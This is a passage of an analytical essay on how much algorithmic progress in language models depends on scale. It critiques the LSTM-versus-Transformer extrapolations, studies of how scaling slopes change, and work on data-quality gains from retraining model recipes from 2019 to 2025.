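The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the large gains come from extrapolating far beyond them. Epoch AI describes the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 10^17 FLOP. An LSTM that matched the 2023 Transformer would need over 10^25 FLOP, about a hundred million times as much. Even the 29-fold gap lies slightly outside the experiments, because the LSTM's fitted curve doesn't reach that loss until nearly 10^18 FLOP.

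The LSTM's power law was fitted only above 10^16 FLOP, so its slope depends on about a tenfold range of compute. The published margin of error on the exponent, 0.001, covers only the fitting of the line. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so the breakdown is more reliable than the total.

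Epoch AI quotes an annual gain of 2.23-fold from an earlier version of the paper. Over eleven years, that compounds to about twice the total in the current version.

The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM, based on strong practice from 2017, and checked that a second layer made it worse. Their Transformer's scaling exponent agrees with those in other studies, but they found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. They accept that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope.

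Their settings give some reason to expect this, because two of them could hold back a larger LSTM more than a small one. In the largest LSTM, about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters belong to the table of tokens, which leaves just over one million for the recurrent layer that processes the text. LSTM training also passed adjustments back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a sequence.

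Results from translation support the same conclusion. RNMT+, the recurrent network with attention and newer training techniques, matched the big Transformer's quality with about the same number of operations, roughly 10^19 FLOP. That would have been impossible if recurrent networks in general were at a 77-fold disadvantage at 2017 compute. The gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured is probably best understood as the gap between a plain LSTM without attention and the Transformer, which includes more than the effect of replacing recurrence.

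Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77-fold figure with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That paper's preprint puts the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and the published version puts it at 9.6-fold. In the preprint, the Transformer accounts for about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the reconstruction. The two studies' estimates for the most important innovation in the list therefore differ considerably, although the statistical estimate is an average over models of many sizes.

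### Whether better methods change the slope

Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a similar division between "compute-independent" changes, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which mainly help large models. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20- to 50-fold from published figures for the compute used to train translation models. The 50-fold figure comes from comparing the Transformer with an ensemble, as the 61-fold translation result does.

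They also tested several changes on small language models of two sizes:

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Flash Attention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the calculation across attention heads, and sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Both were harmful in the smaller network but roughly neutral in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their division.

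The evidence is thin, because two network sizes can't establish a trend and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half. The results for the larger network are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should give them gains of at least 1.

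Most other studies have found that slopes hardly change. Hestness and colleagues reported this for several recurrent designs, and Bansal and colleagues for three translation networks. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of 0.029 to 0.030 at large scale regardless of the optimizer. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) presents as a general observation that exponents depend more on the data than on architectural details, and notes that current theory only partly explains this.

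These findings conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. None of the three experiments compared a plain LSTM with a Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues also found similar slopes when they changed the optimizer or the smaller components. Their result suggests that a change of slope is rare.

This may not be the only innovation whose savings grow with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to the standard Transformer that steepen its scaling curve, so the saving in compute grows with scale. One change, model growth, avoids training each larger network from scratch. The paper also warns that scaling the training settings incorrectly produces a worse curve, so it fits a separate training recipe for each architecture. Without careful tuning, an older method can appear to improve more slowly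 with scale than it actually does.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) suggests that mixture-of-experts networks are also scale-dependent. It cites estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both growing with compute. The reconstruction uses a constant 2-fold gain. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise its total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. The two estimates differ too much to establish the size of the gain, but either would make progress depend even more on scale.

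A developer can guard against this problem by testing each change at several sizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing changes on a "ladder" of networks, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, before training a model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token. At each size, the developers calculated the change's compute-equivalent gain from a curve fitted to the baseline's results. They kept a change only if it saved compute reliably across the ladder and didn't harm stability or test results. This makes them less likely to adopt a change that works only in small networks, but they would still reject one that hurts at every size on the ladder and helps only in larger networks.

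### Retraining the recipes of 2019 to 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the LSTM comparison at a larger scale. Patel and Han came closest to a replication, covering later years and using up to 10^19 FLOP. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

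Loss isn't comparable between different collections of text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 ones, or 1.24-fold a year. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the Transformer since its introduction have saved little compute in small models.

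Better text brought a 12-fold gain, four times Gundlach and colleagues' upper estimate for data. Part of the difference probably comes from how the gain was measured, because filtering can favour text that resembles the test questions. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and computer code, did much worse on these tests than models trained on the older Reddit-based text. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text and need so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat examples.

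The gains from better data could therefore shrink as compute budgets grow, whereas the Transformer's gains increase. Forethought cites a study that found that, with enough compute, it was best not to filter the data at all. Other kinds of better data, such as new expert-written or machine-generated text, can still matter at the frontier, but Patel and Han didn't test them. Epoch AI thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because language models kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.
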